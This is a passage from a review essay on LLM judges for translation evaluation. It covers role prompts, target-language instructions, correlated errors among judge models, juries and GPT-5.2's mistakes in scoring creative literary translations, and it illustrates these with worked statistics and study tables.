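Even if the improvement is real, it might have come from the information in the persona rather than from the role-play. The human raters were the poets, so each persona described the person whose scores the judge had to match. A prompt with the same biography and criticism but no role-play would show whether the role-play is needed.

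### Instructions in the target language

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested instructions in the language of the text being judged. Switching from the plain English prompt raised the scores Gemma gave by an average of 0.83 points out of 5 across languages and tasks and lowered Aya's by 0.32, although both judged the same texts. Scores from the two Qwen models fell by 0.20 and 0.10. The effects on Gemma and Aya differed most for Yoruba, where Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points and Gemma's rose by 0.76.

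Gemma's rise is probably due in part to its unusually low scores with the plain prompt. Correlations with human scores are better evidence. Target-language instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation in the table of African-language results (0.455) and Aya its lowest (0.219). The Qwen models did about as well with them as with English instructions. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that Aya's multilingual training taught it ways of handling other languages that the translated prompts disrupt.

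The problem may instead have been the translated prompts. Native speakers checked only some of them, and the paper lists verified versions only for French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian. None of these is among the 11 African languages used to compute the correlations. A badly worded Yoruba prompt could have made Aya's judgments worse without affecting Gemma's.

The Catalan and English prompts differ in more than language. The Catalan prompt calls the judge "un expert", while the English one calls it an evaluator. The Catalan prompt also asks for a single score, whereas the English one asks for a score on each criterion first. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the instruction language from the effects of the role and the scoring procedure.

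Other studies disagree about which language works better. In *ALBA*, Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026) built a judge for answers to questions about European Portuguese, including its idioms, grammar and wordplay. Language experts wrote 720 answers of varying quality and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers used two-thirds of these to compare prompts in Portuguese and English, with different sets of worked examples. The five best configurations all used Portuguese, and the best differed from the experts' ratings by 0.475 points on average.

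Grading some of those answers requires distinguishing European from Brazilian Portuguese. One explains "crocodile tears" correctly but slips into Brazilian Portuguese in its example, writing *carteira de motorista* for a driving licence instead of *carta de condução*. The experts gave it a 4 and gave a version entirely in European Portuguese a 5. A prompt in European Portuguese might help the judge detect such slips by showing which variety to expect, but Vieira and colleagues didn't test this.

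*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the opposite for Spanish and Basque. Its judges, which had extra training for evaluation, consistently did better with English instructions than with fully translated ones. Fu and Liu also used an English prompt that names the target language, citing earlier evidence that this works better. English is a sensible default when nobody can check a prompt written in the target language. If a native speaker can check it, trying both versions on texts with human scores takes little effort.

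### How to isolate the effect of a role

For literary translation, the most useful roles to compare would be translator and critic, both of which are already in use. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) tells its judge to act as an "experienced and impartial literary critic" when comparing stories, but also gives it background knowledge about creative writing. *MAS-LitEval* (2025) divides the evaluation of literary translations among several specialised agents, so the agents differ in task as well as role. No published experiment seems to compare the critic and translator roles using the same judge and the same translation, with nothing else changed.

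Such an experiment would need four versions of one prompt. The first gives the judge no role, not even "evaluator". The others begin "You are a professional literary translator", "You are a professional literary critic" and, as a control, "You are a professional railway engineer". If the engineer role improves the scores as much as the translator role does, the improvement does not come from assigning the judge expertise in translation.

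Everything else stays the same, including the rubric, worked examples, output format and facts about the book, because small additions to a prompt can have large effects. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026), GPT-5.2 marked errors in English–Russian translations. Its F1 was 31.2% when the prompt defined the types of error and 39.3% when the definitions came with short examples. If a role prompt also included a few such examples, the role would look very effective.

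Each role should also be tested in several wordings, since a paraphrase alone can change a judge's ranking, as Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, found with short Persian literary texts. Repeated runs would show how much the scores vary by chance. The experiment should include judges from several model families and report each judge's results separately, because an average could hide a role that improves one judge's scoring and worsens another's.

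The human scores should come from both translators and critics, working separately. Otherwise the result depends on which profession the researchers happened to ask. In this invented example, the figures are correlations between a judge's scores and each group's:

| Judge's role | Human translators | Human critics |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Critic | 0.45 | 0.47 |

If roles call up the right standards, each role should agree best with its own profession. A simple measure of this is

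$$D = (r_{tt} - r_{tc}) - (r_{ct} - r_{cc}),$$

where the first letter is the judge's role and the second is the human group. Here $D = 0.10 - (-0.02) = 0.12$. A role that made the judge better in general would raise its correlations with both groups equally and leave $D$ unchanged. Severity needs a separate check, by comparing the average scores under each role.

The experiment also has to be large enough to detect a small effect. With 200 translations, a correlation near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06, more than three times the difference of 0.017 between the role prompt and English instructions for two of Mehrabi and colleagues' judges. Using the same translations for every role makes the comparison more precise, but detecting a difference that small would probably still take thousands of translations.

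## What does agreement between judge models show?

When several judge models agree, their scores are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. The scores may still be wrong, because the judges can make the same mistake. Strong disagreement is more conclusive, because it means at least one judge is inaccurate.

### A literary translation study without human ratings

In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two models, LitMT-8B and LitMT-14B, at Amazon Web Services to translate English literature into Chinese. They tested them on 2,000 literary sentences containing metaphors or similes, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the translations from 0 to 100. They collected no human ratings, because people with the necessary skills are scarce and expensive. Instead, they checked whether three other models agreed with Opus about six translation systems. The table shows each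 judge's average scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Judge | Kimi K2 | LitMT-14B | LitMT-8B | DeepTrans-7B | DRT-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.70 (1) | 69.07 (2) | 67.25 (3) | 61.15 (4) | 55.09 (5) | 52.77 (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.06 (1) | 74.50 (2) | 71.94 (3) | 64.41 (4) | 62.07 (5) | 59.96 (6) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87.19 (4) | 88.51 (1) | 88.09 (2) | 88.07 (3) | 81.22 (5) | 77.17 (6) |
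| Qwen3 235B | 82.01 (2) | 82.29 (1) | 81.70 (3) | 79.30 (4) | 67.99 (5) | 64.22 (6) |

Six systems make 15 pairs and four judges make six, so there are 90 comparisons. The two judges agreed in 80 of them (88.9%). On the 12,000 individual translations, Kendall's tau between two judges ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. Lin and colleagues point out that this is at least as high as the 0.36 to 0.38 that Kocmi and Federmann found between GPT-4 and human annotators. They conclude that their evaluation "captures genuine quality distinctions".

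The 88.9% agreement depends heavily on which systems Lin and colleagues chose. They picked six at different levels of performance, and all four judges put five of them in the same order, so every disagreement involves the sixth, Kimi K2. When the judges compared Kimi K2 with LitMT-14B, LitMT-8B and DeepTrans, they agreed in only 8 of 18 cases, which is no better than chance.

Close comparisons also matter most for the paper's main claim, that LitMT-14B is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus gave LitMT-14B 69.07, Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.43 and GPT-5.2 68.68. The agreement check covers six systems, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

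Two of the judges were also connected to systems they judged. Qwen3 235B had written and scored the translations that Lin and colleagues used to train both LitMT models, and it ranked LitMT-14B first. DeepTrans learned from rewards given by an LLM judge, and Lin and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 as an example of the judges used this way. DeepSeek V3.1 scored DeepTrans almost level with LitMT-8B, while Opus scored it 6 points lower. But the Claude judges had no such connection and also ranked both LitMT models above DeepTrans, DRT and Qwen3-8B, so the training connections probably don't fully explain that part of the result.

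The comparison with GPT-4 is the weakest step. Kocmi and Federmann measured how well a judge agreed with people on ordinary text, whereas Lin and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with each other. Claude and Qwen could reach their tau of 0.47 by sharing preferences that no human expert has. A tau of 0.36 is also not a demanding standard, since without ties it means that two raters put only 68% of pairs in the same order.

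Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, make a similar inference about short stories. They had LLMs score 100 stories, half by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Kafka, for qualities like emotional and philosophical depth. Two LLM evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. The scores barely changed when the evaluators received only the title and author of each story. Wang and Zhou conclude that LLM evaluation can achieve "measurement-grade reliability".

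An evaluator given only a title and author can't judge the writing, so its score has to come from prior information about the story. The matching scores suggest that it may also rely on that information when given the text, at least for stories famous enough to recognise. Two evaluators with the same information about a story's reputation would agree closely whether or not either had assessed the story itself.

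### How judges can agree and still be wrong

A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose that each judge's score for a translation is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}$$

The shared error is the same for every judge. It could be a liking for smooth phrasing, for example, or a bias against creative solutions. The individual error differs from judge to judge. Assume that the three parts are unrelated and have variances $t$, $s$ and $e$, the same for every judge. Two judges' scores then rise and fall together because of both true quality and shared error, so their correlation is

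$$r_{\text{judges}} = \frac{t+s}{t+s+e}.$$

Only the first part connects a judge's score to the truth. The correlation between the average of $n$ judges and true quality is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+s+e/n}}.$$

Averaging divides the variance of the individual error by $n$ and leaves the shared error as it was. Here are two invented cases:

| | Large shared error | No shared error |
|---|---|---|
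| Variance of true quality | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Variance of shared error | 0.4 | 0 |
| Variance of individual error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Correlation between two judges** | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| One judge with true quality | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Average of three judges with true quality | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average of very many judges with true quality | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The judges agree equally well in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from the scores alone. Even a thousand judges in the first case would do worse than a single judge in the second, where three judges come close to the truth.

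Repeating a judge's run does not show that its scores are accurate either. Lin and colleagues ran Opus three times on LitMT-8B's translations and got averages of 67.25, 67.25 and 67.23, but an error that Opus makes consistently would affect all three.

### What disagreement proves

Low agreement does set a limit on how good the judges can be. To see why, treat each set of scores as an arrow, so that the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If two judges each correlate $v$ with the truth, each arrow is at an angle $\theta$ from the truth, where $\cos\theta = v$. The two judges can't be more than $2\theta$ apart. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, their correlation with each other must satisfy

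$$r_{\text{judges}} \geq 2v^2 - 1.$$

Two judges that each correlate 0.9 with the truth must therefore correlate at least 0.62 with each other. Solving the formula for $v$ gives $v \leq \sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, so if two judges correlate at only 0.3, at least one of them correlates no higher than 0.81 with the truth. This holds whatever the sources of error are, but it doesn't show which judge is worse.

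High agreement between judges does not guarantee any minimum correlation with true quality. Two judges can agree perfectly and both have zero correlation with quality if they measure only the length of the translation and length is unrelated to quality.

The limit is also loose in practice. If the scores in Lin and colleagues' study roughly follow a normal distribution, their lowest tau of 0.36 corresponds to a Pearson's *r* of about 0.54. The two judges with that tau can't both correlate above 0.88 with true quality, but their correlations with it could be anywhere from 0.88 down to zero, or even negative.

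### Judges and people rating the same sentences

Estimating the shared error requires human ratings of the same texts. Burkert and colleagues collected these for 300 of their round-trip translations, which were translated out of English and back. Their three judge models and three professional linguists each scored how well each translation preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5.

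| Raters compared | Average Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.83 |
| Two people | 0.71 |
| One judge and one person | 0.65 |

The judges agreed with each other much more than with people, as they would if they shared an error. But people are also inconsistent, and that lowers their agreement with everyone, including a perfect judge. The standard correction for noise divides by the square root of each group's internal agreement:

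$$\frac{0.65}{\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.71}} \approx 0.85$$

This estimates how closely the judges' common view would match the people's common view without individual errors. The result would be 1 if the two groups were measuring the same thing. It is lower, so human noise explains only part of the gap between judges and people.

These figures give the model's variances if the linguists' common view is taken as the true quality. One judge's correlation with true quality is then $0.65/\sqrt{0.71}$, or 0.77. The square of this correlation, 0.60, is the share of a judge's variance that comes from true quality. Two judges correlate at 0.83, so shared error contributes 0.83 − 0.60, or 0.23, and individual error contributes the remaining 0.17. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise the correlation with true quality from 0.77 to 0.85 at most.

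These are rough estimates, because the linguists may have shared errors too. The linguists and the judges read the same notes on each sentence's intended meaning and, for some sentences, the same sample scores. The judges look better than they are if all six raters made the same mistake because of the notes, and worse than they are if the linguists shared a mistake that the judges avoided.

The choice of sentences also affects measured agreement. Burkert and colleagues took equal numbers from four bands of judge scores, from very bad to very good. A wide spread of quality raises correlations, so the judges' agreement with people could well be lower on an ordinary batch. Burkert and colleagues nevertheless call their sample a stricter test than everyday use, where most translations score near the top.

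Burkert and colleagues also compare the wrong figures when they say that the judges match people at least as well as people match each other. They set the correlation between the average judge score and the average human score, 0.78, against the 0.71 between two individual people. Averages contain less noise, so they correlate more strongly. Given the 0.71, the average of three linguists should correlate with the average of three others at

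$$\frac{3 \times 0.71}{1 + 2 \times 0.71} \approx 0.88.$$

By this fairer comparison, the judges fall short of a second team of linguists by about 0.10.

### The same mistakes across companies

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether judges from different companies make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct for each pair.

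The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of judges with unrelated errors that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

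The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had been equally accurate but their errors unrelated, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge was right more often than the majority vote (84.2% compared with 77.7%, and 91.2% compared with 88.7%).

Some of this correlation arises because certain pairs are hard. People disagreed about many of them too, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall. The judges were also biased towards "contradiction". It made up about half of the verdicts on the pairs that all nine got wrong, but was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

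Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 290 of those answers were right (90.9%). On the other 681 pairs, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. A team with a limited budget for human review could therefore start with the pairs on which judges disagree, as long as it also checks a sample of the unanimous ones, since voting could not have caught the 29 unanimous answers that were wrong.

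Using better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Kohli cites a rate of 60% on some benchmarks. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time, although real questions often have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

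Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, so two models don't look similar just because both are usually right. More capable judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. The study also found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, so self-preference extends beyond a judge's own model family.

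*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines cases in which Jev, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, was confident but contradicted the human label. Three stronger LLMs, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judged the same cases. All three gave a verdict on 83 of them, and their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of those.

When four judges from different developers contradict a human label, either the judges share an error or the label is wrong. The verdicts alone can't show which, so someone should recheck the label.

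None of these studies involves translation, and their tasks have a fixed set of answers. They show that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors, but the size of the effect could differ for translation scores.

### A shared blind spot in poetry

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write about 15,000 classical Chinese poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, which has strict rules for rhyme and tone. Each model then scored all the poems, including its own, from 1 to 5 on five aspects. Experts in classical Chinese literature rated 150 of the poems on the same scale, 50 from each of the three models that the other judges had ranked highest.

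The LLM judges had rated Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek about equally, but the experts gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72. Gemma did worst on prosody, the rules of sound and rhythm, averaging only 1.72. The LLM judges missed that Gemma's poems often broke these rules and that some had English words in the middle of Chinese lines.

The judges' scores were more consistent for prosody than for any other aspect, but the experts' ratings suggested that the judges were consistently wrong about it. Ma and colleagues had first taken the consistency as a sign that the models had developed reliable criteria for poetic form.

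The next table shows Spearman's rho between the experts' scores and the average LLM score.

| Aspect | All 150 poems | Gemma's 50 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody | 0.196 | −0.176 |
| Theme | 0.309 | 0.622 |
| Emotion | 0.226 | 0.304 |
| Imagery and structure | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| Language | 0.297 | 0.604 |

For Gemma's poems, the judges agreed fairly well with the experts about theme and language but not about prosody, where agreement (−0.176 over 50 poems) was not clearly different from zero. Averaging six judges, as Ma and colleagues did, doesn't help if none of them can detect the metre. An overall score would have combined the aspects and hidden where the judges failed.

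Some of the correlations were low because the experts gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.96 out of 5 for imagery and structure, which left almost no variation for the judges to match. Two scholars rated the poems, but apparently only one scored each poem, so there is no measure of how much experts would disagree. The judges were also models of about 7 to 16 billion parameters, far weaker than those available in late 2026, and they were rating original poems instead of translations. A current model may know the rules of Tang verse much better. The study still clearly shows judges from six developers agreeing about something they were bad at judging.

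### When a jury helps

A jury combines the scores of several judge models, or of several runs of one model. In the simple model of error, combining scores removes individual error but keeps shared error, so a jury should help most where individual error is large. Jawade and Wolfe tested juries on WMT's 2022 translations by averaging the scores that three OpenAI reasoning models, run at high effort, gave each segment.

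| Judge | Ranking systems | Ranking segments |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.96% | 54.00% |
| o1 | 86.13% | 56.37% |
| o3 | 92.34% | 56.12% |
| Jury of all three | 89.78% | 57.07% |
| o4-mini, average of three runs | 87.96% | 56.29% |

The jury beat all three of its members on segments. On systems, it beat o4-mini and o1 but got about seven fewer pairs right than o3 alone. This fits the model, because a system's score is already an average over many segments, which removes most of the random error before the jury is formed. Each judge's bias for or against particular systems remains. If o3 has the smallest bias, averaging its scores with those of two weaker judges makes the ranking worse than o3's own.

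The three runs of o4-mini fit the same explanation. They raised its accuracy on segments by 2.3 points but did not improve its accuracy on systems. Part of the gain on segments may also come from breaking ties.

Jawade and Wolfe report that adding different models improved the results more consistently than adding runs of the same model. Their comparison can't show that variety was the reason, because the models they added to o4-mini were also better at the task. All three models in the jury also came from one company. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.06% on segments, practically the same as the jury.

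*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests single-family and mixed-family juries on general chat answers. In juries made up only of Qwen3 judges, the errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark, so extra jurors added almost nothing. For MiniMax judges, the correlation was about 0.7. Even the mixed juries did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. One reason may be that all the jurors had the same prompt, since an ambiguous instruction can mislead every model in the same way.

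Earlier research was more favourable to juries. Kohli describes a 2024 study in which juries of small models did better than single large judges, but notes that the study compared the juries with the average judge. A jury usually beats its average member because some individual errors cancel out, but beating its best member is harder.

That is still a good reason to use a jury when nobody knows which member is best. Someone who picked one of Jawade and Wolfe's three models at random would have had a two-in-three chance of ranking systems less accurately than the jury. With enough human ratings to identify o3 as the best, they could have used it alone for that task, at a lower cost than running all three.

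Jury agreement can also help to select training data. Jawade and Wolfe used their jury's error marks to train a smaller judge, Gemma 3 12B, with 20,000 examples. Before training, its accuracy on segments was 52.6%. This rose to 53.5% when they kept only the translations to which all the jurors gave the same score, but fell to 51.2% when they also included translations on which the jurors differed by up to 10 points. Because accuracy was measured against human ratings, this is evidence that a jury's marks are better when its members agree. Jawade and Wolfe acknowledge that filtering this way may remove the harder errors, and that the trained judge can inherit any bias the jurors share.

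### A second judge from another company

Researchers often check for self-preference by repeating an evaluation with a judge from a different company. Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Large-Scale English–Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models*. They used OpenAI's o3 to translate 15,000 short English fables into Romanian, then trained an open model, TF2-12B, on the translations. Their main judge, o3-mini, might favour o3 because both belong to the same family, so they also had xAI's Grok-3-mini score the same 100 fables from 1 to 5 on the same five aspects.

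| System | o3-mini as judge | Grok-3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| TF2-12B, compressed | 4.82 | 4.90 |
| TF2-12B | 4.82 | 4.85 |

Nadăș and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the three systems is stable across judges, but Grok could confirm only that o3 came first, because o3-mini rated the two versions of TF2-12B equally. A judge choosing at random would put o3 first one time in three. The systems are also closely related, because one version of TF2-12B is a compressed copy of the other and both were trained on o3's translations.

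The gap between o3 and the other two models shrank from 0.10 with o3-mini as judge to 0.02 and 0.07 with Grok. Nadăș and colleagues find this reassuring because it makes their own model look better. But the gap would also shrink if o3-mini slightly favoured o3. Chance could explain the change too, since the differences are so small and the scores so close to the maximum.

A Romanian speaker trained in linguistics also compared o3, TF2-12B and the untrained Gemma model on 40 fables, and ranked them in the same order as o3-mini had. This is better evidence than Grok's scores because a person is less likely to share a language model's mistakes. However, the test had only one rater, and Nadăș and colleagues rightly call it exploratory.

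The judge mattered most at an earlier stage, when o3-mini's scores for 13 systems decided which one would translate the training data. o3-mini gave o3 4.92, GPT-4.1 4.89 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.84, so the top two systems were both from OpenAI, which also made o3-mini. Having Grok score all 13 systems would have been a much better test of whether the choice depended on the judge.

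## What do LLM judges get wrong in literary translation?

LLM judges miss much of what makes a literary translation good rather than merely accurate, and they sometimes mark a translator's best solutions as errors. These findings come from small studies, and stronger judges are now available. People who score fiction by counting errors make some of the same mistakes, so part of the problem is the scoring method.

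### What an error count leaves out

Besides conveying the meaning, a literary translation has to give the narrator a recognisable voice, give the sentences rhythm and, if possible, keep ambiguous lines ambiguous. This often means departing from the source's wording.

An LLM judge that counts errors can miss a difference in literary quality that a human reader notices. Late in Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, an infatuated writer stops caring about right and wrong. One published translation ends the passage with "things monstrous seemed auspicious and the moral code null and void", and GPT-4o's ends with "the monstrous seemed promising, and the moral law obsolete". Both convey the meaning, but the published ending is stronger. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) report in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* that a student rated the whole passage 6 out of 6 in the published translation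 and 5 in GPT-4o's, while an LLM judge that counted errors gave both −2.6.

Translation scholars use the term *creative shift* for a deliberate departure from the source, made to solve a problem that has no routine solution. In one English text, a character, Sally, "had emerged from her book". A professional translator wrote in Catalan that she had lifted her head, while GPT-4o wrote that she had come out.

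Raters who score a translation by counting errors can deduct points for stiff phrasing, but they can't award any for a good solution. A flat translation without mistakes gets a perfect score, so a brilliant one can at most tie with it. If the rater takes one creative shift for a major mistranslation, the brilliant version loses 5 points and ranks below the flat one.

Human annotators also mistake creative shifts for errors. A Chinese translation of *Wuthering Heights* turned carved griffins into monsters, because griffins have no cultural significance for Chinese readers. One of Zhang and colleagues' student annotators marked this as an error. A student also marked an error where a German "Latin school" became a Chinese type of secondary school, although China has no Latin schools.

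### How the scoring method changes the winner

These examples come from LitEval-Corpus, which contains 188 paragraphs from classic and recent fiction, translated between English, German and Chinese in four directions. Each paragraph has at least one published human translation and versions by nine machine translation systems. Four students marked MQM errors and rated overall quality from 0 to 6. For a sample of paragraphs, they also picked the best and worst of four or five translations without knowing which were human. Four professional translators, two of them published literary translators, rated a sample from 0 to 6.

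The table shows how often each method preferred the human translation to those of the strongest systems, such as GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate.

| Rater and method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Students, MQM errors | 42.7% |
| Students, score from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students, best and worst | 82.1% |
| Professionals, score from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, GEMBA-MQM prompt | 5.4% |
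| GPT-4o mini, literary version of the prompt | 9.6% |

Students preferred the human version about twice as often when they chose the best translation as when they counted errors. Their error counts alone could suggest that machines had caught up with published translators. Expertise also mattered. In the three of four translation directions that the professionals covered, the students' scores favoured the human version only 48% of the time.

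Some of the gap between methods comes from ties, which count against the human translation. Error counts produce many ties, since 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors, while a rater who has to pick the best translation can't declare a tie.

Ties also partly explain the judge's very low figures, as in the passage from *Death in Venice*. But the judge also scored GPT-4o an average of 1.4 points higher than the human translators, and it rated Google Translate above them too. In the students' error scores, the human translators were 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4o.

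Zhang and colleagues treat a preference for the human translation as the right answer, arguing that a professional has read the whole book and can research its background. That is reasonable for published translations, but a rater who correctly prefers a better paragraph by GPT-4o is marked wrong. Such cases can't explain a figure as low as 5%, given how strongly the professionals preferred the human versions.

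The judge's scores correlated moderately with the students' error scores, mainly because of agreement on accuracy. Agreement was weaker on fluency and style, and close to zero on terminology. The human translations followed the source's sentence structure least closely, while the judge tended to score more literal versions higher.

The literary prompt instructed GPT-4o mini to act as a "literary translation critic" and criticise excessively literal translations, and it included literary examples. This raised the model's preference for human translations by only about 4 points. But GPT-4o mini was chosen to save money and was a cheap model even in 2024, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

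### Three versions of each text

*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5.2, on translations of six texts of about 150 words each. There was a poem, part of a short story and part of a thriller in both English and Russian. The English texts were translated into Dutch and Catalan, and the Russian ones into Dutch only, for a total of nine combinations of text and target language.

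Each combination has one version by a professional literary translator, one by GPT-4o, and one made by *post-editing*, in which a second professional corrected GPT-4o's version. The professionals then marked errors in the 27 translations and could award "kudos" for an especially good solution.

To measure creativity, the researchers first listed the places in each source that have no routine translation, such as metaphors and idioms. They call these *units of creative potential*. Doctoral students who were also translators labelled each solution as a creative shift, a reproduction of the source's idea or image, or an omission. The *creativity index* combines these labels with the professionals' marks:

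$$CI = \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{units of creative potential}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{kudos}}{\text{words in the source}}\right) \times 100$$

Error points are errors weighted by severity. Amy Lowell's poem "A Bath" has 172 words, and its published scores imply 24 units. The Dutch human translation has 12 creative shifts, 3 error points and 3 kudos, while GPT-4o's has 5 creative shifts, 48 error points and 1 kudos:

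$$CI_{\text{human}} = \left(\frac{12}{24} - \frac{3-3}{172}\right) \times 100 = 50$$

$$CI_{\text{machine}} = \left(\frac{5}{24} - \frac{48-1}{172}\right) \times 100 \approx -6$$

The post-edited version scored 31. When the researchers calculated the index from GPT-5.2's marks instead, the human version scored 25, the post-edited version 22 and the machine version 18. These scores put the versions in the right order, but the differences between them were small.

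The index favours departures from the source. If a metaphor works equally well in both languages, a translator who keeps it gets no credit for a creative shift, even if keeping it is the best choice. A high score therefore means that a translation is inventive and has few errors, but not necessarily that it is good.

### What GPT-5.2 marked as errors

GPT-5.2 marked 325 errors across the 27 translations, and the professionals marked 284. Only 92 of the judge's errors (28.3%) matched a professional's, so it found about a third of the errors that the professionals did. The table breaks the results down by version. (The error counts in this breakdown add up to slightly different totals.)

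| | Human | Post-edited | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, professionals | 49 | 80 | 157 |
| Errors, judge | 104 | 110 | 109 |
| Errors, both | 14 | 29 | 48 |
| Creative shifts, human annotators | 103 | 66 | 35 |
| Creative shifts, judge | 55 | 56 | 54 |

The professionals marked three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones, while the LLM judge marked about the same number in each. The judge was significantly more likely than the professionals to mark errors in human translations and less likely to mark them in machine translations.

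Gerrits and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of machine translation, but a judge that marked twelve errors in every text, good or bad, would produce the same pattern.

The errors that only the judge marked are better evidence that it treated human and machine translations unequally. The judge found a similar share of the errors that professionals had marked in human translations (29%) and machine ones (31%). But it marked 90 errors in the human translations that no professional had marked, compared with 61 in the machine translations of the same texts.

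The judge mostly marked differences in meaning. Of the 325 errors it marked, it classed 255 as accuracy errors and only 19 as style errors, while the professionals marked 117 accuracy errors and 111 style errors. It caught half of the accuracy errors that the professionals marked, but only a fifth of the style errors. Such a judge is likely to mark creative shifts as errors, because they often change the literal meaning on purpose.

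Of the 38 solutions that earned kudos, the judge marked 15 as errors, 7 of them major. All but one of the 15 were in translations from English. The judge marked about twelve errors in each short text, so some overlap would happen by chance. Knowing how often it marked ordinary passages would help show how much.

In one case, the judge marked a correct translation of the American "second floor" as an error. That floor is one storey above the ground and is called the first floor in Europe, so the human translator correctly wrote *eerste verdieping* ("first floor") in Dutch. The judge was also inconsistent, because it did not mark the same wording as an error in the post-edited version. GPT-4o had written *tweede verdieping* ("second floor"), which is one storey too high.

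Something similar happened with "public library". Dutch and Catalan speakers usually just say "library", and the professionals marked GPT-4o's literal version as an error. The judge accepted the literal version and marked the natural ones as errors.

The judge was less clearly wrong about the phrase "inwardly assenting" than about the floor. The Dutch translator turned the phrase into a full clause meaning "tacitly had to agree". The professional who marked the text awarded this kudos, but the judge marked it as an error. "Had to" adds a hint of reluctance that the English phrase lacks, so another professional might have sided with the judge.

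Cultural adaptation was also the judge's weakest area in Yuan and colleagues' study of novels, where its Kendall's tau was only 0.39 even with a reference translation.

### Recognising creativity

In a separate task, GPT-5.2 received the list of units and labelled each solution itself. It agreed with the human annotators on 359 of 564 labels, or 63.6%, while labelling every solution as a reproduction would have scored 62.4%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is only about 0.24.

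The annotators found three times as many creative shifts in the human translations as in the machine ones, but the judge again found almost the same number in each. It recognised 41 of the 103 shifts that the annotators found in the human translations. Of the 54 shifts it reported in the machine translations, the annotators had classed 37 as reproductions.

Across all 27 translations, the correlation between the judge's creativity index and the professionals' was 0.16, which was not significant (*p* = 0.42). With so few translations, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.5. The study therefore gives no evidence that the judge can measure creativity, but it doesn't rule out a moderate ability.

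The professionals' index averaged 51 for the human translations and −33 for the machine ones, while GPT-5.2's averaged 13 and 9. GPT-5.2 scored the human version higher in six of the nine combinations, whereas the professionals did so in all nine. This suggests that GPT-5.2 could barely tell the versions apart, not that it preferred the machine's.

The judge also marked more errors in poems (137) than in short stories (95) or thrillers (93), while the professionals marked the fewest in poems (84). But almost half of the errors the judge marked in poems came from three versions of one Russian poem, so this is weak evidence about poetry in general.

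Older metrics are not a good alternative. Gerrits and colleagues tested nine automatic metrics, and none had a correlation above about 0.2 with creative shifts. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review of LLM literary translation in which word-overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies.

### The prompts and models tried first

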